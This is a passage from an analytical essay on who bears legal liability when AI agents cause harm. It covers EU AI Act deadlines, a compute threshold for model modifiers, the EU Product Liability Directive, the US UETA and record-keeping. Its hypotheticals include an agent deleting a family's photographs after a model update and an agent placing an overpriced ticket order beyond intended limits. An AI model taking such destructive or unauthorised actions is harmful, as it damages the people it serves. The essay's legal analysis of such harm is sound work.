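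These duties are not yet in force. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation, which postponed them, took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the annotated text of *Article 12*.

A different test applies to general-purpose models. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If M2 took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, the threshold would be $10^{25}$. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

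Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor proxy for a change in behaviour. Rewriting a prompt uses no training computation, and a typical fine-tune uses a tiny fraction of the original amount. The travel company could change its agent completely without approaching the threshold. The rule is better suited to its purpose of deciding who must document a model than to deciding who should answer for what an agent does.

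### Liability for updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without requiring proof of fault. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available is liable as a manufacturer.

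An agent that organises a family's files might delete their photographs after the model's supplier updates the model. The directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use for professional purposes, so the family could claim against the agent's maker and, if the model was defective, against the model's supplier too. If both are liable, the family can recover the full amount from either, and the two companies can divide the cost between themselves.

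The family also needs evidence. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the family has shown to be likely.

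A company that stored its prompts and inputs would have to produce them, which might tempt some companies to keep few records. The presumption for complex cases reduces the advantage of doing so, because a company without records would struggle to rebut it.

The directive would not help Friday's customer, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss such as an overpriced ticket. It also does not cover discrimination alone, so it would not help the rejected job applicant either. Both would have to rely on other rules, such as contract, consumer or equality law.

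Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 US states have adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. According to the official commentary, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The commentary leaves courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if programs become able to learn and rewrite their own instructions.

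A US court applying this law could find the travel company bound by Friday's order without considering M1 or M2. The company could still dispute that the order was its own, and the law allows evidence of security procedures on that point, so the signature and the key store's records would matter. The EU rules give more weight to what changed and who changed it, because they cover safety and liability for defects rather than whether a contract is valid.

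Otsuka and colleagues write that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. That may be fair if they mean a law designed specifically for agents, but the US law already settles a common question about agents, and the EU directive will cover some of the harm they cause. Kech takes the opposite view, that the law is mostly mature and what is missing is proof of who authorised an agent. This fits a payment dispute well, but it fits the silent update less well, where everyone may agree on who authorised the agent and still disagree about who caused the loss.

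### Whether an identifiable operator is enough

GLEIF suggests that it may be more practical to control who directs an agent, and what it is allowed to do, than to determine what the agent is. This supports the objection that most of the records described here are unnecessary. If the airline can identify the travel company and enforce a spending limit, the company can bear the loss from any overspend. The company then has a strong reason to test its models and keep whatever records it finds useful. Nobody else needs to see a digest, and customers avoid the privacy risks of a public log.

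This is largely right for plane tickets. The limit would have stopped Friday's order, and if it had not, a refund would have repaired most of the harm. Requiring every small travel firm to buy attested hardware would cost more than many of the disputes are worth. An operator that must pay for its mistakes may also find a cheaper remedy than a regulator would, such as a price check in its own code.

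The objection depends on someone noticing the harm and being able to put a price on it, which may not happen with the employer's screening agent. If no rejected applicant complains, the employer pays nothing and has little reason to check whether the new model changed the screening standard. To check, an investigator would have to run June's applications through the old and new configurations and compare the results. If the employer has kept neither configuration, knowing its name and legal address won't help her make that comparison.

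Without records, a small firm may also have to pay for a fault in M2 while the supplier, which could fix it for everyone, pays nothing. The firm could insist on signed receipts in its contract, but a supplier with thousands of customers may refuse to negotiate.

The employer could answer the objection without publishing everything, by storing its prompts, inputs and model versions privately and opening them only to a court or regulator. It would publish only a daily root, so that it could not rewrite the records after a complaint. It should also keep the records until after the deadline for applicants to bring a claim, which in some countries is later than the AI Act's six-month minimum.
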